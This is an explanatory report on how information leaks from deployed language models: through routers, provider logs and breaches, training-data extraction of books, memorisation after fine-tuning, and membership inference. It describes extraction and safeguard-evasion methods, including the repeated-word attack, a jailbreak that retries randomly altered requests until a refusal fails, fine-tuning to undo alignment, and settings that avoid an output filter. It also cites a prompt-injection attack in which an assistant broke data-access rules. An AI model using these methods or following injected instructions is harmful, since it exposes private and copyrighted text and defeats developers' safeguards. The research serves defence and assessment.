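# Security and confidentiality weaknesses in deployed AI models, and what they mean for sensitive uses

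## What can leak from a deployed AI model, and to whom

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models on very large collections of text, then deploy them by putting them on servers for customers to use, mostly over the internet. Deployment can put confidentiality at risk, meaning that information may reach people its owner has not approved. A model may reproduce text from its training. The companies that carry questions and answers between customers and the model may keep them or lose control of them. Outsiders may also copy the model or run it without permission.

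Suppose an analyst at a US government agency asks a hosted model, which runs on another company's computers, to summarise a forty-page restricted report. How serious a leak would be depends first on the report's marking. Controlled unclassified information is unclassified US government information that agencies may share only under set rules. Classified information is material whose disclosure a government has formally judged harmful to national security, and only people with a clearance and a need for it may read it. An air-gapped computer has no connection to any outside network, so nobody can paste a document from it into a hosted model on the internet. In this example, the report is controlled unclassified information and the analyst's desktop is online.

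### The path of a request

The analyst opens a chat application, attaches the report and types one line asking for a summary. The application combines the report, the typed line and any earlier conversation into a prompt, which is everything sent to the model in one request. The prompt usually also includes a system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, for instance to write briefly and to decline legal questions. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks issued by the US standards institute NIST, notes that operators often place these instructions in front of the rest of the input. Many applications also use retrieval, which means they look up documents, here perhaps two older reports on the same subject, and copy passages into the prompt so that the model can answer from them. The prompt can therefore hold more sensitive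 text than the analyst chose to send, and the application's operator can store all of it.

The application sends the prompt through an API, the interface programs use to send prompts to a hosted model and receive answers. The prompt may go directly to an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own computers to answer customers' prompts, or first to a router, a service that passes prompts on to one of several providers. Developers use routers to manage their keys, switch between models, cut costs and keep a fallback, according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026).

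A router's operator can read every request and answer that passes through it. Web encryption protects a message between two endpoints, and the router is one of them. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the router ends the encrypted session with the application, holds the request in plain text, and opens a second encrypted session to the provider. The application identifies itself with a key that the router issued, and the router replaces it with the key of an account in its own pool, so the provider may have no record of who the analyst is. The application also cannot verify that the answer it receives is the one the provider sent.

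Someone who can only watch the network between these endpoints learns less. They cannot read the words, but they can still see the sizes and timing of the messages and the address of the server. Even the router that Xie and colleagues designed, which seals the text inside protected hardware, exposes length and timing unless someone adds padding.

At the provider, software cuts the prompt into tokens, short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word. It runs them through the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. This produces logits, which are scores for every possible next token. The software picks a token, usually one with a high score, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. A three-hundred-word summary takes roughly four hundred rounds. The customer normally receives only the chosen tokens, but some interfaces also return scores, which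 give a curious outsider more information.

Answering a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the model has not "learned" the report. The report persists only in whatever copies the companies along the path have kept. It could enter the weights only if someone later used a stored copy for training, most plausibly in fine-tuning, which is the further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of data.

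Providers commonly keep copies of prompts and answers for operations, safety checks, abuse monitoring, training or other business purposes, for periods ranging from days to indefinitely, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. Some offer zero data retention, a promise not to store prompts or answers once a request is complete. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) points out that when a prompt passes through a router, logging and access depend on how the providers behind the router handle it. The chain may also include a cloud operator, a reseller and the model's developer. HD Moore, chief research officer of the security company Dragos, told Cybernews that "a privacy flag only binds the first hop", meaning the first service to receive the prompt.

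The summary returns by the same route, so every party that could read the report can also read the summary, which is likely to be as restricted as the report and is quicker to read. If the application is an agent, a model that acts through tools, the model's output may be a request to search a shared drive or send a message. The application carries out that request, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. An agent that takes twenty steps over the report may send the report's text along the whole route twenty times.

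### Four things to lose

The analyst's request involves four assets, each with a different owner: the training data, the user data, the model itself, and control over who may use the model. Vassilev and colleagues group the first three under "privacy compromise". These three are worth separating because a hospital whose records went into training faces different risks from a developer whose weights are stolen.

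Six kinds of parties might take one of these assets. An ordinary user has an account and can send any prompt. Another customer shares an application or a machine with the analyst. A network observer sees encrypted traffic. An intermediary, such as a routing service or a reseller, handles the text as part of its business. An insider works for one of the companies in the chain and has access to its logs or its weights. An outside intruder has no legitimate access and has to steal a credential, break into a server or find an unsecured one.

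**Training data.** Models memorise some of their training text in their weights, and an ordinary user can sometimes recover it by asking. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), recovered nearly all of a copyrighted novel from one commercial model without access to logits, although most of their attempts with other books and models yielded a tenth of the text or less. Training datasets also contain secrets. SC Media's *Leaky chatbots* reports that the firm Truffle Security found more than 12,000 live keys and other credentials in open training datasets. An insider or intruder could copy the dataset without prompting the model. The analyst's report is at risk by this route only if someone trains a model on it, which agencies that train their own models may do. Neal Ziring of the US National Security Agency warned in 2022, in remarks that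 SC Media quotes, that an attacker could query such a model to extract facts about its data.

**User data.** This covers prompts, attached files, retrieved passages, answers and saved conversations, and all six kinds of people have some way to reach it. The owner may lose control of it before any attacker is involved. Samsung employees, as SC Media recounts, disclosed semiconductor source code by pasting it into ChatGPT for debugging. An analyst who pastes a controlled report into an unapproved service makes the same kind of disclosure. After that, the intermediaries matter most. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) tested 428 routers, most of them free ones from public communities, and found that 17 touched cloud credentials the researchers had planted as bait. The sample is weak evidence about large commercial routers, but it shows that some operators use what they can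 read.

Intruders have reached providers as well. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, describes a test in which Dragos placed traceable fake secrets in two million prompts and found breaches at three providers. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, writes that none of the three knew of the intrusion until Dragos told them. Techno-Science, in *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers*, rightly stresses that the test does not show that every provider leaks. For the analyst, the three providers' ignorance is perhaps more troubling than the breaches, because a provider can honestly report no known breach while someone is copying its traffic.

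**The model.** A developer's main secret is the weights, because anyone who holds them can run the model without the developer's logging or limits. An insider or an intruder could copy the files. An ordinary user has to work through the API, and can at best infer properties of the model or build an imitation from its answers. Vassilev and colleagues observe that attackers often want this knowledge because knowing the weights and design makes other attacks stronger. This category also includes the system prompt, which is part of the operator's design. Theft of a model is mostly the developer's problem, but if the analyst's agency has fine-tuned a model on its own reports, the weights may contain passages from them, and the agency has to guard the file as it guards the reports.

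**Control over use.** Here the thief wants to use the model. An API key is a string of characters that identifies a paying account and lets anyone who has it send prompts at the owner's expense. SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers* describes how the security firm Permiso deliberately published such a key in 2024. Strangers tried it within minutes, and about forty days later they ran more than 75,000 prompts through the account in two days. Intruders need no key if a model answers without a login, and *How many states are there in the United States?* (Stevens, 2026) reports that scanners looking for such models keep sending that question to decoy servers. An authorised user can also exceed their permission with a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. A stolen key would first cost the analyst's agency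 money. If the same login also opens saved conversations, the thief would get the report as well.

### Leakage by the model and leakage by the service

Some of these losses are leakage by the model, meaning that its output reveals information held in its weights or prompt. Others are leakage by the service around it, as when someone leaves a database open, a router keeps a log, or an employee browses stored conversations. One can usually tell the two apart by asking whether the loss would still have occurred if the model had returned nothing.

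ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* summarises three inference providers' accounts of recent incidents, all of which count as service leakage by that test. At Together AI, a coding agent exposed a credential that let an outsider download stored prompts. At Phala, an attacker compromised a server that was processing requests. Novita misconfigured its routing and sent some customers' requests to the model developer MiniMax. A better-behaved model would not have prevented any of these incidents. That includes the one at Together AI, because the coding agent was a tool in the company's own software work and the prompts it put at risk were in storage.

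The distinction matters because a remedy for one kind of leak does very little for the other. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change what a trained model reveals, protects training data. According to Vassilev and colleagues, it gives no guarantee against extraction of the model. It also does not protect a prompt stored in a log file. Deleting logs does not remove a document that the model's weights already encode. A buyer told that a service is "private" should ask which of these protections the seller means.

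Two kinds of leak involve both the model and the service around it. The first is prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) cites an attack on Microsoft's Copilot in which a message from outside led the assistant to break data-access rules without the user clicking anything. The secret was in the model's output, but the service delivered the hostile message to the model and provided the means of sending data out. The second is training on stored prompts. If a service keeps prompts and a model is trained on them, the model may leak them months later.

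For the analyst's report, the main routes out are these.

| How the report escapes | Who obtains it | Kind of leakage | What would address it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The application shows a saved conversation to the wrong account | Another customer | Service | Account permissions, early deletion |
| A router or reseller logs the prompt | Intermediary | Service | A direct connection to the provider |
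| An employee reads stored prompts | Insider | Service | No storage, narrow staff access |
| An attacker copies prompts while a server processes them | Outside intruder | Service | Server security; a no-storage promise does not help |
| A provider forwards the request to another company | Intermediary | Service | Tests of where requests actually go |
| Message sizes and timing hint at the subject | Network observer | Service | Padding, altered timing |
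| A retrieved document contains hidden instructions and an agent sends text out | Whoever planted the instructions | Both | Limits on the agent's tools and data |
| A provider trains on the stored prompt and a stranger later extracts passages | Ordinary user | Both | A ban on training with customer prompts |

A single pasted report is more likely to leak from the provider's servers than from the model. An intruder needs to break into a server only once to get the report word for word. For the report to leak through training, the provider must keep the prompt and train on it, and the resulting model must memorise that particular text. Ahmed and colleagues note that models memorise far from all of their training data. The risk of a leak from the model is greater when an agency fine-tunes it on thousands of its own reports, because the agency has then put the text into the weights itself.

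## Recovering training data from commercial models

A model can leak a training document only if it has memorised enough of the document and someone can extract that text. Memorisation is the encoding of specific training text in a model's weights, and it shows up as an unusually high probability that the model will write that text. Extraction is the recovery of memorised text by querying the model. Successful extraction proves memorisation, but a failed attempt is only weak evidence that the text was not memorised. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* that weights can encode a passage that no prompt reliably brings out.

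### Measuring memorisation

The probability that a model writes a given passage is the product of the probabilities of the passage's tokens, each given the tokens before it. If a model gives every correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.99, it will write the whole passage about 60% of the time. At 0.87 per token, it will do so about 0.1% of the time.

In the standard test, the tester gives the model 50 tokens of known training text, called the prefix, and checks whether it produces the next 50 verbatim. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes this 50/50 split as common practice, and Ahmed and colleagues say that developers use the same procedure in the reports they publish with new models. Fifty tokens is about 37 or 38 English words, long enough to make a chance match very unlikely.

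Testers often run the test once with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. This can miss passages that users could extract. Suppose a model is nearly certain of 49 tokens in a passage, but at one point it gives the correct word a probability of 40% and a synonym 45%. Greedy decoding picks the synonym every time, so the tester records no extraction. A chat application usually picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so it would produce the true passage in about 40% of answers. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) warns that developers' reports based on greedy decoding may differ substantially from what users can get. It proposes counting a passage as extractable if a stated number of queries has at least a stated chance of producing it.

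If each query independently has probability p of extracting a passage, the chance that at least one of n queries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.001, 1,000 queries give about a 63% chance of success. An attacker who wanted a 95% chance would need about 3,000 queries, which is not many for a program. Extraction is no longer practical if p is one in a billion, because 1,000 queries then give only about one chance in a million.

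Tests can also overstate memorisation, because English is predictable enough for a capable model to complete many short phrases it hasn't memorised. Cooper and colleagues measured this effect with OLMo 2 32B, whose training set is public. Given the start of a Wikipedia passage from the training set, the model produced the next 10 tokens exactly about 7.5% of the time. The rate was about 1.8% for comparable passages that were not in the training set, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions were false positives.

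The prompt can also make it look as though a model has memorized text when it hasn't. A chatbot told to repeat a sentence will do so whether or not the sentence was in its training data. Other researchers had proposed a subtler method, which searches for a short prompt that yields a chosen sentence, and had demonstrated it on a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. Cooper and colleagues used the same method to produce a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training ended.

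Their remedy is to apply exactly the same scoring to control passages that the model cannot have seen, and to claim memorisation only for a passage that scores above a threshold set by those controls. With 99 controls and a tolerated false-positive rate of 1%, a passage has to outscore all 99. For books and the open model Llama 3.1 70B, this method gave probability thresholds as low as 10^-27. A passage can therefore count as memorised even though nobody could ever obtain it by sampling. Cooper and colleagues reserve "extractable" for memorised text that a model will almost certainly produce within a realistic number of queries. Extractability is what matters for confidentiality when outsiders have only an API.

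### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, a model that continued whatever text it was given. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 that it could reproduce training text verbatim. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) reports that this text included personal contact details and copyrighted passages. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that early attacks on generative models extracted hundreds of training sequences, some of them rare and sensitive.

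Chatbots were harder to test. Developers train them further, a step known as alignment, to follow instructions and decline certain requests. A chatbot that receives half a sentence tends to reply to it instead of finishing it. A low score on the standard test could therefore mean that the model had memorised little, or only that it no longer completed text on demand.

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Milad Nasr and colleagues extracted training data from ChatGPT by asking it to repeat one word forever. After several hundred repetitions, the model began producing other text. Most of it was nonsense, but a small fraction was copied directly from its training data. According to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), ChatGPT emitted training data 150 times more often under this attack than in normal use. OpenAI had not published the training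 set, so Nasr's team counted only passages of at least 50 tokens that exactly matched text in a large collection OpenAI had probably used. The longest match was slightly over 4,000 characters. The attacker could not control which text came out, so the method is a poor way to look for a particular document.

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the published version of this work, describes two attacks that undo alignment and reports extracting thousands of training examples from ChatGPT and other commercial models. One attack used fine-tuning. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) explains that Javier Rando fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public API to weaken its alignment, then recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles that the model had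 memorised in its original training.

### Whole books from production models

Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract thirteen specific books from four commercial models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. Eleven of the books were in copyright in the United States. The researchers chose mostly books that an open model was already known to have memorised heavily, so the sample favours successful extraction.

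In phase one, the researchers cut short the first sentence or two of a book and asked the model to continue. They counted an attempt as promising if one unbroken run of matching words covered at least 60% of the missing part. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied straight away. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used a jailbreak that resends a request with random alterations until one version succeeds, up to 10,000 times. This crude method can work because, by the repeated-query formula, a safeguard that holds 99.9% of the time will probably fail at least once in a thousand independent attempts.

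In phase two, the researchers repeatedly asked the model to continue, without giving it any more of the book. They stopped when the model refused or signalled the end of the book, or when they reached a fixed number of requests.

They scored the result by near-verbatim recall (nv-recall), the share of the book's words that the model reproduced in long, nearly exact passages. To find these passages, software matches runs of words that appear in the same order in the book and the output. It joins runs separated by no more than two words and discards anything shorter than 20 words, then joins the remaining runs separated by up to ten words and discards anything shorter than 100. The scores probably understate what the models produced, because the 100-word minimum is far above the usual minimum of about 37 and the method misses passages that come out in the wrong order.

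For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the results were these.

| Model | Share of book recovered | Longest near-verbatim passage | Altered requests before compliance | Requests to continue | Cost of phase two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | 258 | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | None needed | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | None needed | 52 | $8.16 |
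| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | 5,179 | 31 | $1.37 |

Each row shows a single run, with settings tuned to that model, and Ahmed and colleagues warn against using the figures to rank the models. They also extracted more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most experiments recovered far less, and attempts to extract one in-copyright novel, *The Duchess War*, failed at phase one on all four models. Attempts also failed at phase one for a novel published in July 2025, which the researchers included as a control because none of the models could have trained on it.

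A low percentage can still be a lot of text. GPT-4.1's 4.0% amounts to about 3,200 words, and Grok 3's 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* to about 3,700. GPT-4.1's score also reflects its refusals more than how much it memorized. The model stopped at the end of the first chapter, but the researchers recovered more when they started again from the opening of each chapter and retried after refusals. GPT-4.1 sometimes refused a request and later complied with the same one. In informal trials, the ChatGPT website gave the researchers four chapters of *The Great Gatsby* that they could not reliably get through the API.

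Ahmed and colleagues notified the four developers on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. By late November, Anthropic had withdrawn Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat application. When the period ended on 9 December, the procedure still worked on some systems, which the researchers do not name. All four models date from 2025, so the results do not show whether models released in 2026 resist the procedure better.

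### Fine-tuning that restores recall

GPT-4.1's refusals suggest that a model may have memorised much more text than it will output. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on a task that a writing assistant might perform. They cut books into excerpts of 300 to 500 words, had GPT-4o summarise each excerpt at half its length, and trained the models to reconstruct the original text from the summaries. They then gave the fine-tuned models summaries of excerpts from other books, 81 copyrighted works by 47 authors, and collected 100 answers for each excerpt.

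Liu and colleagues mainly measure the share of a book's words that fall inside matching runs of at least five words, pooled over all the answers. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged 7.4%, and its longest matching passage was 26 words. After fine-tuning on one author's books, the three models averaged 35% on other books by that author. Training on Haruki Murakami's novels alone gave an average of 49% on books by 32 other authors, and the highest scores reached 85 to 90%. The longest single passage exceeded 460 words. Training on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels worked about as well on the one book used for that comparison. Machine-written stories worked much less well. From this, they concluded that fine-tuning on text from the original training data restores a model's access to what it had memorised.

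Cooper thinks the headline percentages are invalid because five words are far too few to rule out coincidence, and because a detailed summary supplies the names, events and word order from which a good model could rebuild a short phrase. Liu and colleagues delete any five-word run that also appears in the prompt, but this does not catch a phrase assembled from scattered hints. Cooper's most telling figure comes from Liu and colleagues' own experiment with machine-written stories. After GPT-4o was trained on them, its coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* rose from 6.3% to 19.4% while its longest matching passage stayed at 18 words, so the measure can evidently triple without any sign of longer recall.

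Cooper also asked for a control that runs the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained. Liu and colleagues report a chance level of about 11%, which they calculated by comparing a model's answers about one book with the text of an unrelated book. This comparison accounts for common phrases, but it cannot detect leakage from the prompt, because the summaries describe a different book from the one used for scoring. Cooper co-wrote the study with Ahmed and so has a stake in how the field measures memorisation, but the objections are specific enough to check, and those about the coverage figures seem right.

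Cooper does accept the long passages as genuine extraction. In Liu and colleagues' tests on other authors, runs of five to nine words made up 77% of the covered text, while runs of 50 words or more made up 5.6%, or roughly 3% of an average book. The share was much larger for a few books. Fine-tuned GPT-4o, for example, reproduced 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of at least 50 words.

Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B from both before and after alignment, which allows a more direct test. In the original model, Liu and colleagues found coverage as high as 92% and a passage of 2,680 words, which is too long to be chance. Coverage fell to between 10.5 and 24.5% in the aligned version, and fine-tuning on Murakami raised it again to between 50 and 80%. The weakness of the measure affects the exact percentages, but the pattern is hard to explain unless alignment had left the memorised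 text in place.

Price limits the threat to some extent. Cooper estimates that generating the answers from GPT-4o alone cost about $11,500, and the attacker needed the book to write the summaries, so the method is impractical for pirating novels. It matters more for confidentiality that a customer with ordinary fine-tuning access can weaken a safeguard that the developer installed.

### Deduplication, refusals and filters

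Deduplication removes repeated copies from the training data before training. This addresses a known cause of memorisation, since *Beyond Disclosure* lists duplicated examples among the conditions that raise measured memorisation, along with larger models and longer prompts. But deduplication keeps one copy of each text, and software that looks only for exact duplicates will miss altered copies. Liu and colleagues searched two web collections, totalling more than 8 trillion tokens, for the longest passages they had extracted. About 61% had no exact match, but many of these turned up when the search ignored capitals and punctuation.

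Refusal training changes how a model responds to requests, but the Llama evidence suggests that it leaves most of the memorised text in the weights. It still gives some protection against casual users. GPT-4.1's refusals limited Ahmed and colleagues to part of one chapter in most of their runs, and even that took thousands of attempts. Refusal training protects much less against someone who can retry automatically, and very little against an outsider who has the weights and can fine-tune them.

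An output filter checks the model's answer before the customer sees it and blocks text that matches protected material. Google runs one on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Liu and colleagues often received an empty response with a notice naming the book the model had been about to reproduce, and the filter lowered some of their scores. Ahmed and colleagues also encountered the filter, but they found settings that mostly avoided it and then recovered three-quarters of *Harry Potter*.

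To block a passage by matching, a filter also needs a copy to match against, which is a bigger problem for confidential text. Liu and colleagues infer from the notices that Google keeps reference copies of the books. A provider can do that for bestsellers, but it has no reference copy of a medical letter that entered a web crawl unnoticed. Even with a copy, a matching filter would let through a paraphrase that reveals a patient's diagnosis.

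### From famous books to a rare record

The book studies do not show that a model that can recite a novel can also recite a confidential report from the same training set. Liu and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.70) between a book's number of ratings on the website Goodreads and how much of it their models reproduced. Popular books appear in pirated libraries, study guides, reviews and many quotations, while most internal reports are not copied or quoted this widely. Even with published books, most of Ahmed and colleagues' attempts recovered little.

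Cooper's note is about copyright, but its standards also apply to a claim that a model has revealed a private record. Suppose someone gives a chatbot a patient's name, hospital and symptoms and receives a convincing discharge letter. The chatbot may have written it from those details and a general knowledge of such letters. To show that the letter came from training data, one would need a match too long or specific to be chance, a prompt that did not supply the answer, and a comparison with the chatbot's output for patients whose records the model cannot have seen.

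An attacker has the same difficulty telling a real record from an invented one. Ahmed and colleagues could compare each output with the published book, but someone hunting for an unknown report has nothing to compare the answers with, and may not know the opening words needed to prompt the model. The 63% in the earlier calculation is the chance that the true passage appears at least once in a thousand answers, and the other 999 or so may look equally plausible. Repeated answers would be a clue, and membership inference, which tries to decide whether a given record was in the training data, may help to sort the answers.

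Rare text can still be extracted, though. Researchers call a string k-eidetic memorised if they can extract it and it appears in at most k training examples, so the most worrying case is k = 1. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) tests this case with a benchmark of 100-token sequences that each occur only once in the training data of GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small open model. *Beyond Disclosure* lists rare or unique sequences among the factors that can increase measured memorisation. The contact details extracted from GPT-2 are further evidence of the risk. None of these sources gives an extraction rate for ordinary single-copy documents in a large commercial model, which is the figure an agency would most want.

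Short leaks can also do harm. The 37-word (50-token) convention keeps researchers from mistaking predictable prose for memorised prose, but phone numbers and passwords are much shorter and much less predictable. If a model correctly completes a random ten-digit number in a single attempt, and the prompt did not contain the number, chance is a poor explanation. A vendor that tests only for 50-token passages could therefore report no extraction from a model that gives out phone numbers.

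Rarity offers some reassurance only if the record really is rare in the training data. Inside an organisation, a single report can exist as several drafts, an attachment to a dozen emails and quoted text in every reply. Cooper and colleagues treat near-duplicates as the same content, because the model has still been trained on the material despite small differences in wording. An agency that trains a model on its own archive may therefore give a restricted report some of the repetition that made the novels so easy to recover.

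## Training a model on confidential records

Suppose the analyst's agency fine-tunes a model on 20,000 of its restricted reports so that staff can ask it about past cases. Some of the reports contain an informant's telephone number. Someone who can query the model knows the words before the number and tries to get the model to complete the sentence. Their chance of success depends heavily on how often the number appears in the reports.

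In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) measured how repeating personal details in fine-tuning data affects whether a model reproduces them. They put 800 email addresses and telephone numbers into a set of fine-tuning data, each between one and 50 times, and trained four small open models on it for three passes. They then gave each model the text preceding an address or number and counted how often it supplied the missing value. Llama 3.2 1B supplied 16% of the values that had appeared five times, 64% of those that had appeared ten times and 95% of those that had appeared twenty times. Gemma 2 2B supplied 88% at ten copies, while Gemma 3 1B supplied almost none at ten and 62% at 50. To check that the frequent values weren't just easier to learn, the researchers also trained Gemma 2 2B on the same 50 values at each number of copies.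 It supplied none of them at one copy, 36% at five and 90% at ten.

An informant's number could easily appear in ten reports. However, the agency can't use these results to determine how many copies are safe, because two of the models revealed most values at ten copies, while the other two didn't reveal most values even at twenty.

### Why fine-tuning exposes records

A developer's original training run covers trillions of tokens, often in a single pass. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests that a single text in such a run may leave little trace in the model. In fine-tuning, by contrast, each record is one of a few thousand, and the model trains on it several times. In Noor and colleagues' experiment, the model trained thirty times on a number that had ten copies in the data.

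Names, keys and telephone numbers are at particular risk because general knowledge of English does little to help a model predict them. Once the model has learned the format of a telephone number, it can improve its prediction only by memorizing the digits.

*CTIGuardian* (2025) reports leakage from two models fine-tuned on cyber-threat material. When given the preceding text, the models reproduced 12 to 14% of IP addresses and email addresses exactly, and 18 to 20% of port numbers and software versions. The addresses are better evidence of memorisation, because a model may get some port numbers and versions right without having memorised them. Port 80, for example, appears in many reports.

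A test on real hospital records gave a less alarming result. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 26,306 German discharge summaries to write follow-up plans. Patients' names appeared in the input text but not in the plans the models learned to write. When the attacker supplied the text preceding a name, Llama 3.2 1B completed one name correctly, the same number as before fine-tuning. When the attacker also supplied the name's first letter, fine-tuning raised the number of correct completions from 25 to 91, but the 91 covered only 15 different names.

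The researchers also counted any name from the archive that the model produced, even in the wrong place. The number of different names rose from 719 before fine-tuning to 1,334 after. The model that produced the 719 had not been trained on the hospital's files, so a list of real patients' names does not by itself prove a leak.

Repetition explained less than a quarter of the variation in which names the hospital model leaked. This seems to contradict Noor and colleagues, but they trained their models to supply the private value, whereas the most frequent names in the hospital files were in page headers irrelevant to the follow-up plan. Szep and colleagues suspect that a name's usefulness to the task matters more than its frequency. Smaller datasets do not always leak more, since they also found much less leakage from a smaller set of 2,553 pathology reports, where names were sparser.

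The attacker's knowledge also makes a large difference. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) found models highly resistant to extraction after fine-tuning with LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of additional weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. Noor and colleagues also used LoRA, but their attack started from the exact words before the secret, while the attack in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* started from an almost empty prompt. If an agency's reports follow a template, it should assume that attackers know the words before a secret, because anyone who has seen one report knows how the others begin.

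All of these rates come from small models. Szep and colleagues tested models with up to 12 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). In models with 8 billion or more, fine-tuning did not consistently increase the number of names recovered, although the larger models produced more names before fine-tuning. The rates could be quite different for the far larger commercial models that agencies might fine-tune.

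### Membership inference

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record, or a close copy, tries to find out whether the model trained on it. Attackers use extraction to obtain text they don't already have.

Whether a record was in a model's training data can itself be confidential. Suppose an agency that investigates fraud has trained a model on its case files, and a company director still has the emails he once sent to a colleague. If he can establish that his emails were in the training data, he learns that the agency has them and can guess who handed them over. Similarly, if a model was trained only on the files of an HIV clinic, anyone who can establish that a patient's letter was in the training data can guess that the patient was treated there.

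Most tests of whether a model was trained on a record use the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts each token of the record. A model usually predicts text it has trained on slightly better than similar text it has not. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's loss before and after fine-tuning. In one test, loss fell by an average of 0.393 per token on training records and 0.331 on unseen records from the same source. Most of the gain therefore came from learning the subject, and large improvements on a few specialist terms could dominate the average. The paper's attack instead slides short windows along the text and counts how many show the fine-tuned model predicting better than the original.

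Researchers often measure such attacks by AUC, the probability that the attack gives a randomly chosen training record a higher score than a randomly chosen unseen one. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. Chen and colleagues' attack averaged 0.839 over eleven datasets, compared with 0.754 for the best earlier method. When the threshold was set so that 1% of unseen records were wrongly flagged, the attack found 14.6% of the training records.

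How much an attacker learns from a positive result depends on how strongly they already suspected that the record was in the training data. If a record was as likely as not to be there, a positive result at that threshold raises the probability to about 94%. If only one candidate in a hundred was in the data, the probability is about 13%, because false positives outnumber true ones. The director has good reason to suspect that the agency holds his emails, so he would learn a lot from a positive result, while someone testing every name in a telephone directory would learn little. The attacker also needs the model's loss on every token of the submitted text. Anyone who holds the weights can calculate this, and vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, can return the necessary scores, but an ordinary chat window does not show them.

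#### Disputed results on large models

Several earlier papers reported successful attacks on the original training data of large models, with AUCs around 0.8. Many of them used older documents as the training records and newer ones as the unseen records. One popular benchmark, WikiMIA, used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and after the start of 2023. A program can tell these apart by subject matter and phrasing without consulting the model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, recount that a simple word-counting classifier identified 94.7% of WikiMIA's supposed training records with 5% false alarms, far better than any published attack on that benchmark. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) concludes that such evaluations cannot be trusted. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, found strong differences of this kind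 in all six datasets they examined.

Wang and colleagues built a fairer test from open models whose developers had published the shuffled order of the training data. They took a copy of each model saved partway through training and compared text it had already been trained on with text that came later in the order. Word-based classifiers could no longer separate the two groups, and none of six published attacks did significantly better than chance on Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

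An attack that requires much more computation works to some extent. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters to learn how a model behaves with and without a given record in its training data. Even with 128 of these reference models per attack, AUC stayed below 0.7 for models trained in the usual single pass. When the researchers halved one model's dataset and trained on it twice, AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. This change brought training closer to the conditions of fine-tuning, and the increase is consistent with the stronger results of Chen and colleagues.

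An outsider has a further difficulty in proving that a record was in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues that nobody can know a test's false-alarm rate without comparison records that could equally well have been in the training data but were not. The agency itself can easily obtain such records by holding back a random tenth of its reports before training.

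An organization should not use membership scores to decide which reports are safe from extraction. In Noor and colleagues' experiments, scores from Chen and colleagues' method were barely better than chance at predicting which values could be extracted from the models (AUC 0.544). Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between the risks of membership inference and extraction.

### What differential privacy guarantees

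Differential privacy's limit on the influence of any one record has an exact form. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in a single record, M the training procedure with all its random choices, and S any set of models that might result. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

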